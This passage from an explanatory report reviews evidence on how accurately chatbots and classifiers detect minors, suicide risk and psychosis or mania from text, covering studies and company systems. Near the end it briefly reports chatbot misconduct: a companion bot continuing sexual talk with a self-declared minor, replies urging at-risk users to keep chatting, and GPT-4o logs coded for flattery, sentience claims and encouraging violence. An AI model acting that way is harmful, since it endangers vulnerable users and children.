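Namvarpour and colleagues do not say in their method description who or what assigned the reference labels, and they did not verify anyone's age. They call the flagged posts "teen relevant" and avoid claiming that teenagers wrote them. If the labels came from people who read the posts, the figures measure agreement with those readers rather than with the writers' real ages.

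An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2025), did describe its labels. One researcher read 100 posts and judged whether a teenager had written each one. Agreement between that researcher and GPT-4o-mini, corrected for chance, was 0.74. The model also gave almost identical answers across five runs, which suggests it was consistent but not that it was accurate. The researchers then used it on 5,535 posts. It selected 497, and a manual check reduced these to 318. Some of the 179 rejected posts may have been off topic rather than written by adults, so the rejections do not give a false positive rate.

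The 1,000 posts used to check the classifier in the later study may also have differed from the posts in the main study. The published rates imply that the classifier flagged about 24% of the posts in the check, but it flagged 66% of the 9,884 candidate posts in the main study, so the positive predictive value of 0.954 might not hold there.

Another approach is to label writers by the age they state. *Adolescence to Adulthood Online* (2026) collected Reddit posts whose writers identified themselves as young, and left out memories such as "As a teen, I loved to cook" unless the writer also indicated that they were still young. People can lie about their age, but these labels don't depend on a reader's guess. The dataset covers only people who state their age, so it can't show how well a detector would find those who don't. It also counts anyone up to 24 as young, so it is little help in separating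 minors from adults unless someone relabels it.

People posting on Reddit often explain their situation to strangers, and may give their age to get better advice. A teenager who asks a chatbot to shorten an essay has less reason to mention their age. But the chatbot may receive hundreds of messages from that teenager, while the Reddit classifier is given one post.

### What ChatGPT's age prediction uses

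OpenAI's age prediction system relies heavily on information outside the dialogue. According to *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the model uses how long an account has existed, when the person is usually active, how they use the service over time, and the age they have stated. The company's current help page also mentions the "general topics you talk about". Of the signals OpenAI names, this is the only one that clearly comes from what users write. OpenAI does not explain how heavily the model weights these topics or whether it also uses their wording.

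Biometric Update's *For ChatGPT, OpenAI rolls out age inference system similar to YouTube’s* classes OpenAI's system as age inference, which uses patterns of behaviour, rather than age estimation, which may use a face. Behaviour can help when the text is uninformative. A fourteen-year-old who asks for a pancake recipe may use ChatGPT at four o'clock every weekday and not during school hours. But a teacher might keep similar hours and ask about the same homework. Because the system combines behaviour with text, its accuracy can't show how well OpenAI could predict age from conversations alone.

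OpenAI says it defaults to the teenage experience when it is unsure of someone's age or has incomplete information, whereas the implicit-minor system defaults to "not a minor". If both followed these rules strictly, OpenAI would treat a user who had left no clues as a teenager, and the implicit-minor system would treat the same user as an adult. OpenAI's rule should miss fewer children but restrict more adults. How many more depends on how sure the company needs to be before it treats someone as an adult, and it has not given that figure in its descriptions of the system.

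OpenAI says its prediction of a user's age can change over time, and that it stops making predictions once the user has verified their age. The current teen version of ChatGPT began rolling out in August 2026 (Constantin, *ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026).

Outside testers have found cases where ChatGPT seems not to follow the cautious default. In Common Sense Media's tests, accounts registered to adults stayed in the adult version after testers gave their age as 13. The registered age may have outweighed what the testers said in conversation, at least at first. The organisation's October 2026 assessment also concluded that ChatGPT failed a test of age assurance linked to California's new law, according to the L.A. Times article *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026).

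OpenAI objected that parental controls may not yet have been fully active, a claim the testers reject in Daily Sabah's *ChatGPT for Teens deemed ‘unacceptable risk’ to children*. That objection bears more directly on missing alerts to parents than on whether the system recognises a child. Still, a failed test does not give an error rate, and neither do the assessment's more than 4,000 prompts, because the testers sent them from accounts whose registered ages, 13 to 17, already identified the users as minors.

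### The reported 12% error rate

In March 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's age prediction system was "at one point" classifying minors as adults about 12% of the time, citing people familiar with the matter (*OpenAI's Bid to Allow X-rated Talk Is Freaking Out Its Own Advisers*, reprinted by Hindustan Times). An OpenAI spokeswoman replied that the company's age prediction performed similarly to the rest of the industry's and would never be completely foolproof. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* gives the same figure but takes it from the Journal, so it is not independent confirmation.

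If the 12% error rate is right, the system correctly identified about 88% of minors at the time. According to the article, about 100 million under-18s use ChatGPT each week, so the same error rate across all of them would mean about 12 million minors classified as adults. The sources did not give the date of the measurement, the group of users tested or the reference label used for age. OpenAI may have since improved the system or changed its threshold.

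Neither the Journal's article nor OpenAI's descriptions of the system give the share of adults it classifies as minors. Complaints covered in press reports, such as TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring*, show that this happens but not how often. A system that misses 12% of minors would be impressive if it flagged 1% of adults and much less useful if it flagged 30%.

The directly prompted model in the Chinese benchmark missed about 12% of minors, roughly the same share as OpenAI's system. The match is probably a coincidence, because the model classified single synthetic dialogues, while OpenAI's system classifies real accounts using mostly non-textual signals.

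### Services that exclude minors

Anthropic starts with explicit cues to age. Claude.ai users must confirm at sign-up that they are at least 18. If a user later says in a conversation that they are younger, a classifier flags the statement for review. Anthropic disables the account if the review confirms that it belongs to a minor. The review matters because "I'm 15" may be a quotation or a line of fiction, or a child may have typed it on an adult's account.

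A classifier for stated ages will miss minors who never mention their age, and a minor who knows the rule has a reason not to mention it. When Anthropic described these checks, it said it was developing another classifier to detect subtler conversational signs, but it published no error rates for either. The Chinese safeguard model's results suggest that training the new classifier on conversations in which users state their age would not be enough for it to recognise users who only hint at it.

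Companion services face the same problem. Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters, used to accept users from the age of 13, or 16 in the EU. It began restricting open-ended chat for under-18s in November 2025, as Namvarpour and colleagues note in their earlier study. When a service bars minors from a feature, a wrong age estimate can shut out an adult or let in a child. Recognising a child's age is also not enough if the chatbot doesn't change its replies. In their later study, Namvarpour and colleagues describe a post by someone who said a bot kept using sexual language after they told it they were underage.

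### Why 17 and 18 are so hard to separate

A cue helps tell two age groups apart only if it is more common in one than in the other. Twelve-year-olds and thirty-year-olds differ in where they spend the day, who pays their bills, and whether they need permission to go out. A seventeen-year-old and an eighteen-year-old may be in the same class, revise for the same exam and live with their parents, so their writing may not show which of them has turned eighteen, even though the law treats them differently.

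Suppose a detector estimates age without bias, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of two years, and flags everyone it estimates to be under 18. It would mistake a twelve-year-old for an adult only if its estimate were at least six years too high, which would happen about once in 740 cases. It would almost never mistake a thirty-year-old for a minor. But an error of six months would be enough for someone aged seventeen and a half to pass as an adult, and that would happen 40% of the time. Halving the standard deviation to one year would only reduce this to 31%.

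A single error rate for all minors hides these differences. If the same detector examined equal numbers of users at each age from 13 to 17, it would miss about 16% of them overall (taking each group at its midpoint). It would miss about 1% of the thirteen-year-olds, and half of all the misses would be seventeen-year-olds. The reported 12% for ChatGPT might follow a similar pattern, or it might include many younger children who say little about themselves. The difference matters because mistaking a thirteen-year-old for an adult exposes a much younger child to adult material. An operator would need to publish its error rates by year of age to show which pattern it has.

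An operator can catch more of the older minors by flagging anyone whose estimated age is below 20. The hypothetical detector would then miss 11% of people aged seventeen and a half instead of 40%. It would also flag 77% of people aged eighteen and a half, up from 40%, but the change would barely affect people aged thirty. OpenAI's cautious default should have a similar effect, with most of the extra false positives among the youngest adults.

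The readers scored 54.8% on the boundary dialogues, barely better than guessing, which fits this account. The evidence is weak, though, because there were only five such dialogues, and one or two unusual ones could have changed the result.

Existing tests also blur the line between minors and adults by using school as a substitute for age. The Chinese benchmark labels its study dialogues by curriculum stage, and the Reddit prompt counts a mention of high school as a strong clue that the writer is under 18. Many pupils turn 18 before they leave school. A detector that follows these rules would tend to flag them as minors until they finish, and to miss a seventeen-year-old who has already started university or a job.

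## How well acute distress and suicide risk can be detected

A detector for suicide risk could be designed to predict whether the text mentions suicide or self-harm, whether a clinician who read it would rate the person as at risk, or whether the person will go on to attempt suicide. The answers often differ. A crime writer may mention suicide without being in danger. A man who tells a chatbot that he has found a new home for his dog and written letters to his children may not mention suicide, but a clinician would want to ask him about it. Most patients whom clinicians rate as high risk do not go on to harm themselves.

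Most chatbot studies test whether a detector can identify messages that mention suicide or that people rated as showing risk. The labels come from people who read the same text as the detector, and the studies do not track what the writer did next. Often a language model wrote the messages. A detector with 99% sensitivity in such a study could still be much worse at identifying people who will attempt suicide.

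### Predicting an attempt

*Risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviors* (Franklin et al., 2017) combined 365 studies that followed people over time to see what predicted suicidal thoughts, attempts or deaths. No type of risk factor predicted these outcomes much better than chance, and predictions had not improved in 50 years. Few of the studies tested several factors together, though, so a combination might have worked better.

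Combining risk factors helps identify psychiatric patients who are more likely to die by suicide, but it still flags many who will not and misses many who will. *Suicide risk assessment* (Teismann, Janssen and Heering, 2026) describes a meta-analysis of 37 studies that used at least two factors to identify a high-risk group. Over about five years, 5.5% of the high-risk patients died by suicide, compared with 0.9% of the others. Of all the patients who died by suicide, 44% were outside the high-risk group.

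Clinicians' own judgement is no more reliable. In another meta-analysis that Teismann and colleagues cite, clinicians had seen no risk in 70% of the patients who injured themselves after leaving hospital. About 80% of the patients they judged to be at high risk did not injure themselves. These clinicians had treated the patients in person, and someone who labels a transcript usually knows far less, although people may tell a chatbot things they would not tell a clinician. According to the same review, suicidal thoughts and behaviour go undisclosed in 50 to 60% of cases.

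Machine learning still does not predict suicide and self-harm reliably. Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, reviewed 53 studies, most of which used health records or registries. Depending on the outcome and the study design, the algorithms had a sensitivity of 45 to 82% and a specificity of 91 to 95%, but a positive predictive value of only 6 to 17%. The reviewers found them no better than older risk questionnaires and too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who should get treatment. Few of the algorithms used anything like a conversation, so the review cannot show how much months of someone's chats might improve predictions.

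Other reviews sound more encouraging because they report a different measure. *Predictive Performance of Machine Learning for Suicide in Adolescents* gives an area under the curve of 0.84 for suicide attempts, which means the model would score a randomly chosen adolescent who attempted suicide higher than one who did not 84% of the time. This measure doesn't account for how rare attempts are, so a model can do well on it even if most of its flags are wrong. *Meta-analysis of the strength of exploratory suicide prediction models* cites an earlier review that found this problem in 17 models. They classified people accurately overall, but their accuracy in predicting a future suicide was "near zero".

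Even an explicit statement of suicidal thoughts is weaker evidence of a later death by suicide than it may seem. Teismann and colleagues illustrate this with a study of more than 80,000 people who answered a questionnaire about their mood. About 1 in 3,000 of those who reported no suicidal thoughts died by suicide over the next four years, compared with about 10 in 3,000 of those who reported such thoughts almost every day. Even so, about 99.7% of the people with near-daily thoughts did not die by suicide during that time. *Known unknowns and unknown unknowns in suicide risk assessment* reports a meta-analysis in which suicidal thoughts did not significantly raise the odds of suicide among patients with mood disorders, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out odds more than twice as high.

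Between 11 and 17% of people who have attempted suicide say they had neither suicidal thoughts nor a plan beforehand. If this is accurate, a detector could not have found either in their earlier messages.

A chatbot would also have to predict over a shorter period than most of these studies did, because the aim is to detect whether someone is in danger tonight. Teismann and colleagues modelled the effect of shortening the period for patients who had just left psychiatric hospital, using an assessment with 56% sensitivity and 79% specificity. For each suicide it correctly predicted, the assessment would give about 77 false alarms over a year but about 4,600 over a single day, because so few of these patients die by suicide on any one day.

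Detecting distress is still useful, because someone who writes that they want to die needs a response now, whether or not they would have attempted suicide. Teismann and colleagues describe assessing how severe a person's suicidal thoughts and plans already are, and acting on them because doing nothing would be unacceptable, without claiming to predict the outcome. They also quote the English guideline on self-harm, under which clinicians should not use low, medium and high risk categories to predict suicide or to decide who gets treatment. By the same reasoning, a chatbot has good grounds to ask about suicidal thoughts that a user describes, but a developer would struggle to justify a score meant to forecast what the user will do.

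### A filter for single messages

In *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025) report some of the highest accuracy figures for detecting a crisis in text. They tested a filter from Verily, a health technology company. The filter, a language model with detailed clinical instructions, first decides whether a message shows a crisis and then names the type.

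The researchers used language models to write 1,800 test messages. Half were crisis messages, with 100 in each of nine groups: suicide, self-harm, psychosis, eating disorders, substance misuse, abuse, neglect, violence towards others, and mixtures of these. "Crisis" therefore covers much more than suicide risk. The other half were routine health messages on topics such as appointments, insurance, test results and diet.

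Compared with two clinicians' labels, the filter missed 9 of the 900 crisis messages (sensitivity 0.990) and wrongly flagged 7 of the 900 routine ones (specificity 0.992).

The test was easy partly because about 91% of the crisis messages stated the risk explicitly, as in "I want to kill myself". A filter that recognised every explicit message and missed every ambiguous one would have had a sensitivity of 91.1%. Only about 80 messages were ambiguous. If all nine of the tested filter's misses were among them, its sensitivity for ambiguous messages would be about 89%.

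The routine messages were also nothing like the crisis messages. None of the routine categories covers grief, a bad day at work or an argument with a parent, so a filter could have scored well just by separating emotional messages from administrative ones. The clinicians' near-perfect agreement (a kappa of 0.99) suggests that few messages were hard to judge.

Nelson and colleagues then tested the filter on 794 mental health messages from a content moderation dataset built by NVIDIA. Here a crisis meant suicide or self-harm. They compared the filter's results with those of two general safety filters, one from OpenAI and one from NVIDIA.

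| Filter | Sensitivity, Verily's messages | Specificity, Verily's messages | Sensitivity, NVIDIA's messages | Specificity, NVIDIA's messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verily | 0.990 | 0.992 | 0.982 | 0.859 |
| OpenAI | 0.419 | 0.999 | 0.882 | 0.899 |
| NVIDIA | 0.759 | 0.756 | 0.907 | 0.886 |

On NVIDIA's messages, the Verily filter still missed very few crises, but it wrongly flagged about 56 of the 397 harmless messages, probably because these were also about mental health, so topic no longer distinguished them from crises.

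On Verily's own messages, OpenAI's filter missed 523 of the 900 crises and NVIDIA's missed 217. But both filters were built for other categories of harm, and the test counted an unflagged message about neglect as a miss even if the filter wasn't designed to detect neglect. The sensitivity of OpenAI's filter ranged from 0.097 to 0.916 depending on the type of crisis. On NVIDIA's messages, where every crisis involved suicide or self-harm, the gap between the Verily and OpenAI filters shrank from 57 percentage points to 10. NVIDIA's result on those messages may be too favourable, because it had used some of them to train its filter.

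Half the messages in both tests were crises, so Nelson and colleagues also estimated what share of flags would be correct if 2% were. Based on the results for Verily's messages, the estimates were 72% for the Verily filter and 90% for OpenAI's. The 90% depends on a single false flag among 900 routine messages, and two more would have cut it to 72%. If the Verily filter's specificity in a real service is closer to its specificity on NVIDIA's messages, only about 12% of its flags would be correct. The researchers conclude that people should review the flags.

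The filter detected crises more reliably than it identified their type. It made at least one mistake about the type in 88 of the 898 messages it flagged in Verily's set. These mistakes could matter a great deal to the user, because someone with a violent partner needs different help from someone thinking about suicide.

Eight of the nine authors work for Verily and own shares in it. One of them helped label both sets of messages, including 55 messages in NVIDIA's dataset whose labels the clinicians reversed. The corrections may well have been right, but a test by an independent team using its own messages and labels would be stronger evidence.

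### An audit of real conversations

Simulated messages can't show how often a detector fails in practice. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,000 real conversations with Ash, Slingshot AI's mental health support chatbot. The users had agreed to share their conversations for research.

The chatbot Ash has two safeguards. The chatbot is supposed to recognise signs of suicidal thinking or self-injury and give crisis resources. A separate classifier monitors what the user writes and shows a crisis banner when it detects risk. It selects possible cases by their similarity in meaning to earlier examples, and a language model then checks them.

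The researchers used another language model as a judge to find cases that the classifier had missed. The judge read each conversation four times. If it flagged a conversation that the classifier had not, two psychologists reviewed the conversation, and a third settled any disagreement. In September 2025, one flag in four readings was enough for a review. This produced more false flags than the psychologists could review, so the researchers required at least three flags for the December conversations.

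| | September 2025 | December 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations sampled | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Judge flagged | 576 | 224 | 800 |
| Classifier had also flagged | 300 | 156 | 456 |
| Sent to psychologists | 276 | 68 | 344 |
| Psychologists confirmed | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Chatbot gave crisis resources | 42 | 35 | 77 |

The classifier missed 80 conversations in which the psychologists found suicidal thoughts or self-injury. The psychologists did not review the 456 conversations that the classifier caught. If all 456 were genuine, the classifier caught 85% of the genuine cases that the judge flagged, which is the highest share possible.

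The chatbot gave crisis resources in 77 of the 80 conversations that the classifier missed, which is good evidence for having two safeguards that work separately.

All three failures involved self-injury rather than suicidal thoughts. In one, the user wrote the ambiguous abbreviation "SH" at the end of the conversation. In another, the chatbot persuaded the user to contact someone but did not give a helpline number. In the third, it talked the user through an urge to self-harm without offering resources, and the user later wrote that the urge had passed. The chatbot seems to have recognised the risk in at least the last two, so the audit's failure count includes some incomplete responses as well as failures to detect risk.

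Stamatis and colleagues report a failure rate of 0.38%, or 3 of the 800 conversations that the judge flagged. But the psychologists had found no suicidal thoughts or self-injury in 264 of those conversations. Excluding them raises the rate to 0.56% (3 of 536), and it would be higher still if some of the classifier's 456 flags were wrong.

A larger problem is that the judge could have missed cases too. To check, the researchers drew 600 of the 20,000 conversations at random and gave them to clinicians who did not know what the judge or the classifier had decided. The clinicians found suicidal thoughts or self-injury in six. The judge had flagged all six, and the chatbot had given crisis resources in each. The judge had also flagged five of the other 594.

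The judge caught all six genuine cases, a sensitivity of 100%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 54 to 100%. A judge that misses one case in five would still catch six out of six about a quarter of the time (0.8⁶ = 0.26). The result makes it unlikely that the judge misses most cases, but six cases are too few to distinguish an excellent judge from a mediocre one. To show that sensitivity is above 94%, the researchers would need about 60 genuine cases, and the judge would have to catch all of them. At one case per hundred conversations, that would mean reading about 6,000 conversations.

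The rate of false flags is better established because the sample contained 594 conversations without risk. The judge's specificity was 99.2% (interval 98.1 to 99.7%), but only 6 of its 11 flags were correct. That is acceptable when a psychologist reads the conversation next, but it would be more troubling if a flag led straight to a call to the police.

The researchers also found no failures to give resources in 600 conversations, and conclude that Ash failed to do so in at most about 0.5% of all conversations. But only about 1% of the sampled conversations involved risk, so a failure rate of 0.5% overall could mean that Ash failed in half of the conversations that involved risk.

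The random sample also suggests that the live classifier's sensitivity could be well below 85%. If 1% of the 20,000 conversations involved risk, the classifier missed 80 of about 200, or 40%. But the sample contained only six cases, so the true number could easily be about 400, in which case the classifier missed 20%.

Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, so the company was largely evaluating its own product. But they counted the three debatable cases as failures, and the blinded sample was a sensible check. Users who choose to share their conversations may differ from those who refuse, for example by being less distressed or more trusting. The psychologists judged whether a conversation contained suicidal thoughts or self-injury, but nobody followed the users to see who later attempted suicide.

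### How far clinicians agree

All these results rely on clinicians' labels, so it matters how consistently clinicians judge the same conversation. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) examined this for VERA-MH, a test of how safely chatbots respond to people at risk of suicide. Clinicians wrote ten fictional users who differed in their suicide risk and in how open they were about it. Language models played these users in 90 conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

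Three clinicians rated each conversation on five aspects of the chatbot's behaviour, including whether it noticed signs of risk and whether it asked about them. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.77, which is fairly good. But in 27.5% of their disagreements, one clinician chose the best rating and another chose the worst, "High Potential for Harm".

A language model using the same rating form had an agreement score of 0.81 with the clinicians' consensus. But the four models tested as judges found only 77 to 85% of the behaviour that the consensus rated as potentially very harmful. An overall agreement score can hide these misses because it also counts agreement on safe replies.

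Both agreement scores describe ratings of the chatbot. To measure how well clinicians could judge the user, Bentley and colleagues compared the risk level written into each fictional user with the level clinicians assigned after reading the conversation. The two matched in 72% of ratings, and when they differed, the clinicians nearly always chose a lower level. The clinicians may have overlooked signs of risk, or the language models may have failed to express the risk they had been told to portray. Real users also have thoughts that their messages don't convey, and no reader could recover those from the transcript.

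The simulated users followed their instructions about openness even less closely, with the clinicians' ratings matching the intended level only 37% of the time. This weakens the test for guarded users, who are the hardest to detect. The language model and the clinicians seemed to agree more closely when the user was in imminent danger or spoke openly, although the numbers were small.

The chatbots also explored risk poorly, a weakness Vowels and colleagues found too. GPT-4o, acting as judge, gave half of the 90 conversations the worst rating for confirming risk, because the chatbot had not properly checked whether the user was suicidal or currently safe.

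VERA-MH comes from Spring Health, a mental health company that employs both the researchers and the clinicians who did the rating. Clinicians who share an employer and train together on the same rating form may agree more than clinicians from different services.

### Coded language and context

People often avoid the word "suicide", and some use slang such as "unalive" instead, partly to get around moderation on social media. About 9% of the crisis messages in Verily's test used slang or masked language, but many of these were still easy to understand. "The urge to unalive myself is getting stronger" is explicit to anyone who knows the word "unalive", and a developer can add it to a keyword list.

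A private code is much harder to detect. One Ash user had explained a code of shapes and colours for self-harm, suicidal thoughts and how close the user was to acting on them. Later, the user sent only the symbols. The classifier did not flag these messages because they contained nothing explicit about suicide or self-harm. The chatbot interpreted the symbols and gave crisis resources. A classifier would need the earlier explanation as well as the later message to detect the risk.

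Context can also show that an alarming message is harmless. *SuiChat-CN* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built from 20 public Chinese Telegram groups about suicide. In one example, a keyword list would flag a person who writes about dying and suicide, but a friend's reply makes it clear that the person has just lost a game. In another, a keyword list would miss someone who uses ordinary words as code for drugs and death, because the danger becomes clear only from their other messages about life having no meaning.

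The benchmark contains 13,312 stretches of conversation from 1,406 users. The researchers had a language model suggest words that might signal suicide risk, including homophones, abbreviations and euphemisms, asked two psychology experts to remove the false ones, and collected the messages around each use of the remaining words. Trained annotators then placed the user in one of six categories. These range from no risk through low mood and suicidal thoughts to an attempt, with a separate category for encouraging suicide or attacking others. In an analysis of 442 of the signal words, 37.6% of the high-risk cases contained only implicit signal words.

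Wang and colleagues tested more than 40 language models with and without the surrounding conversation. They measured performance with F1, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value into a score out of 100, and averaged it over the six categories. When the models had a few labelled examples, removing the surrounding conversation lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 76.4 to 73.4 and GPT-5's from 72.0 to 69.2.

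These drops are smaller than the examples suggest, and a few models even improved without context. This is possibly because the researchers always kept the message containing the signal word, and all the messages came from groups about suicide, so that message was already informative on its own. Context mattered more for some models that the researchers had trained on the task. The score of one of these, Qwen3-32B, fell from 84.2 to 74.9.

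The models were particularly poor at identifying suicide attempts. Of the six models with published results for each category, five classified between 45 and 59% of attempts correctly, and DeepSeek-R1 classified 82% correctly. The models also identified attempts poorly when given only the beginning of a conversation, and improved substantially only when given most of it. Annotators for this benchmark assigned the "attempt" label after reading the chat, so the label does not establish that the person attempted suicide.

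These scores may be too high for ambiguous conversations, because the researchers discarded cases on which the annotators could not agree. They also had 17 language models vote on the labels for 11,189 conversations, and left the 36% without a two-thirds consensus out of training and evaluation. A group chat can be harder to follow than a conversation with a chatbot because several people talk at once, though it can also be easier if a friend explains what someone meant.

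### Distress that builds over many messages

Risk can also emerge gradually, as Vowels and colleagues argued. A user might mention losing a job, then sleeping badly, then not wanting to bother their friends, and finally ask how life insurance works. Each message has an innocent explanation, but together they would worry a clinician.

*Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) notes that tests usually present distress in a single message, and that the few studies that vary how it appears mostly concern suicide. One of those studies gave three assistants the same statements separately, in one combined message, or over five turns. Such studies suggest that how the statements are arranged can change how a model responds.

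The same paper cites a study in which models became more likely to acknowledge suicide risk after a user had disclosed it several times. Some of their replies were still unsafe, with 14% encouraging the user to keep chatting.

Researchers have started to build tests with longer conversations, but they label them in different ways. *MHDash* (2026) contains 1,000 ten-round dialogues between a user and an AI, and gives each dialogue as a whole a risk level. Researchers can use these labels to check whether a detector reaches the right answer by the end of a dialogue, but not whether it could have done so earlier.

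Labelling each message makes it possible to measure how long a detector takes to recognize risk. For *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026), annotators judged the risk at every turn using only the conversation up to that point. They considered the user's intent and whether the danger was growing, rather than relying on keywords. A detector tested this way can't use later messages to judge an earlier turn. This matters when a user reveals a plan in the fourth message and leaves after the sixth, because a detector that needs all ten rounds would miss that person even if it scored perfectly on complete dialogues.

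## How well psychosis and mania can be detected

Psychiatrists diagnose psychosis and mania from what people believe and from how they talk, sleep and behave. A chatbot user may write down their beliefs, but most of the other evidence is lost. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) quotes the American psychiatric manual's definition of delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence". To apply that definition, somebody has to offer conflicting evidence and see how the person responds. A clinician does this in an interview, but it may never happen in a chat.

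| Sign | What a clinician observes | What typed chat preserves | Innocent explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delusion | The person keeps the belief when questioned | The belief, often unquestioned | Faith, fiction, a joke, a true report |
| Disorganised thought | Speech wanders or stops making sense | Muddled messages, unless the writer tidies them | Haste, dictation, several unrelated requests |
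| Pressured speech | Fast talk that is hard to interrupt | Long or frequent messages | A deadline, enthusiasm |
| Grandiosity | Claims of special powers or importance | The claims themselves | Ambition, role-play |
| Little need for sleep | The person feels rested after a few hours, and relatives confirm it | A remark about sleep, or messages at 4 a.m. | Night shifts, a new baby |

Some of the more useful signs of psychosis may be lost when people type instead of speak. Tan, Lieu and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Ultra-High Risk Outcomes Using Linguistic and Acoustic Measures*, analysed 45-second talks by 41 young people in Singapore who had mild or brief psychotic symptoms. The 12 who developed psychosis within a year of their talk had spoken fewer words per minute and hesitated more than the 15 whose symptoms had eased. The groups did not differ significantly in how coherent their speech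 was, the measure a developer could most easily calculate from typed text.

A detector built for schizophrenia may miss mania. Zhang, Carrió and colleagues (2026) write in *Linguistic Markers in At-Risk Mental States Using Natural Language Processing* that speech in schizophrenia is less coherent and simpler in structure, whereas people with bipolar disorder tend to talk more and jump from idea to idea. Most of the research below concerns psychosis. OpenAI's estimate of how many users show possible signs of psychosis or mania combines the two, so it doesn't show how well the company detects mania on its own.

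### Measuring incoherent speech

Incoherent speech can contain many connecting words. *Modeling Incoherent Discourse in Non-Affective Psychosis* gives the example of a patient who talks about tension and joy, joins the sentences with "when", "then" and "so", and concludes, "Therefore, I already have conned you." Counting connecting words would not reveal the problem, because the sentences are joined grammatically but their meanings are unconnected.

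Researchers have tried to measure meaning with latent semantic analysis, which represents each word as a vector, a list of a few hundred numbers, based on which words tend to occur together in a large collection of texts. The vector for "doctor" is similar to the one for "nurse" but not to the one for "gravel". According to *Linguistic findings in persons with schizophrenia*, the first study to use the method this way distinguished people with schizophrenia or a related disorder from healthy people with 80% accuracy.

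Bedi, Carrillo and colleagues (2015), in *Automated analysis of free speech predicts psychosis onset in high-risk youths*, applied the idea to whole phrases. Their software split a transcript into phrases and averaged the word vectors in each one to get a phrase vector, L. It then calculated the cosine of the angle between each phrase vector and the next, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The average is the transcript's first-order coherence:

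first-order coherence = average of cos(Lᵢ, Lᵢ₊₁)

First-order coherence compares each phrase with the next, and second-order coherence compares it with the phrase after that. Suppose someone says, "I fed the dog. He fell asleep. Interest rates rose." If the cosine similarity is 0.6 between the first two phrases and 0.1 between the last two, the average first-order coherence is 0.35 and the minimum is 0.1. The minimum, which marks the sharpest break in the conversation, was the most useful coherence measure in the study.

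Bedi and colleagues interviewed 34 people aged 14 to 27 who were at high risk of psychosis, for about an hour each, and followed them for up to two and a half years. Five developed psychosis. The researchers plotted everyone by three features: minimum coherence, the length of the longest phrase, and the use of words such as "that" and "which". They drew the tightest possible shape around the 29 who had not developed psychosis, and all five who had developed it fell outside. The researchers reported 100% accuracy in leave-one-out testing, in which each person is classified by a model built from everyone else.

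That figure is hard to reconcile with the method. Each corner of the shape is a participant, and a solid shape in three dimensions has at least four corners. When the researchers left out a participant at a corner and redrew the shape around the rest, that participant would have fallen outside it and been wrongly predicted to develop psychosis. The test they describe should therefore have misclassified at least four of the 29. The 100% probably measures how well the shape fitted the people used to draw it.

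Even if the method had truly detected all five people who developed psychosis, the evidence would be weak, because the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity would run from 48% to 100%. The ordinary clinical ratings used for comparison classified 79% of participants correctly, but predicting that nobody would develop psychosis would have been right for 85%.

Later studies reported lower accuracy. *Prediction of psychosis across protocols and risk cohorts using automated language analysis* (Corcoran, Carrillo and colleagues, 2018) used speech from 93 high-risk people at two sites. Tan and colleagues report its accuracy as 83% and Zhang and colleagues as 79%, probably because the figures come from different groups of participants. *A machine learning approach to predicting psychosis* (Rezaii, Walker and Wolff, 2019) studied 40 people and found that those who later developed psychosis had packed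 less meaning into their sentences and talked more about voices and sounds. According to Zhang and colleagues, these two signs together predicted psychosis with 90% accuracy.

These are the only three of the 15 studies in Zhang and colleagues' review that set out to test prediction. The review's findings on coherence also conflict. Three studies found lower coherence in high-risk people than in healthy ones, one found that most high-risk people spoke much like the healthy group, and another found higher coherence. Hitczenko, Cowan and colleagues (2021) reported a negative result in *Automated coherence measures fail to index thought disorder in individuals at risk for psychosis*.

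A larger test suggests that the measure itself is flawed. *Reduced linguistic coherence in psychosis defies semantic similarity accounts* (He, Grodzki and colleagues, 2026) compared 131 computational measures with human ratings of coherence in 6,302 English, Danish and Chinese texts. Only six tracked the ratings consistently across the three languages, and only weakly. The average similarity between neighbouring words, a common measure in earlier research, was not among them. The paper illustrates why with the sentence "A fox jumped over the tree", which scores 0.160 on word similarity, lower than the scrambled version "fox tree jumped over the a", which scores 0.194.

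In the same study, raters who did not know the speakers' diagnoses could still tell some groups apart from picture descriptions by 94 people. They rated descriptions by patients in a first episode of psychosis as clearly less coherent than those by healthy people, and descriptions by people with chronic schizophrenia as somewhat less coherent. Ratings for the high-risk group, which early detection is supposed to help, did not differ significantly from those for healthy people.

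Chat creates further problems for these measures. A healthy user who asks for a soup recipe and then for help with a tax form would look incoherent, while someone who has written forty pages about a secret broadcast could look very coherent because the subject stays the same. If these measures work at all, they are more likely to detect disorganised thinking than a well-organised delusion.

### The chat logs of 19 users

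Research on chatbots has focused on what users believe. Moore and colleagues collected logs from 19 people who said they had been harmed by chatbot use, or whose families said so. Some came through a support group, and some had appeared in news reports. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. About half of the users had developed pseudoscientific theories, such as a way to travel faster than light, about half had long discussions about whether AI was sentient, and three felt they were being watched.

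The researchers, who included a psychiatrist, read samples of the logs and wrote 28 codes for what a message might contain. Ten apply to users, such as delusional thinking, isolation and suicidal thoughts. The other 18 apply to the chatbot, such as flattery, claims to be sentient and encouragement of violence. A Gemini 3 model scored messages from 0 to 10 on each relevant code, using the three preceding messages as context. The researchers counted a score of at least 7 as a match, or at least 9 for codes about harm and a few others.

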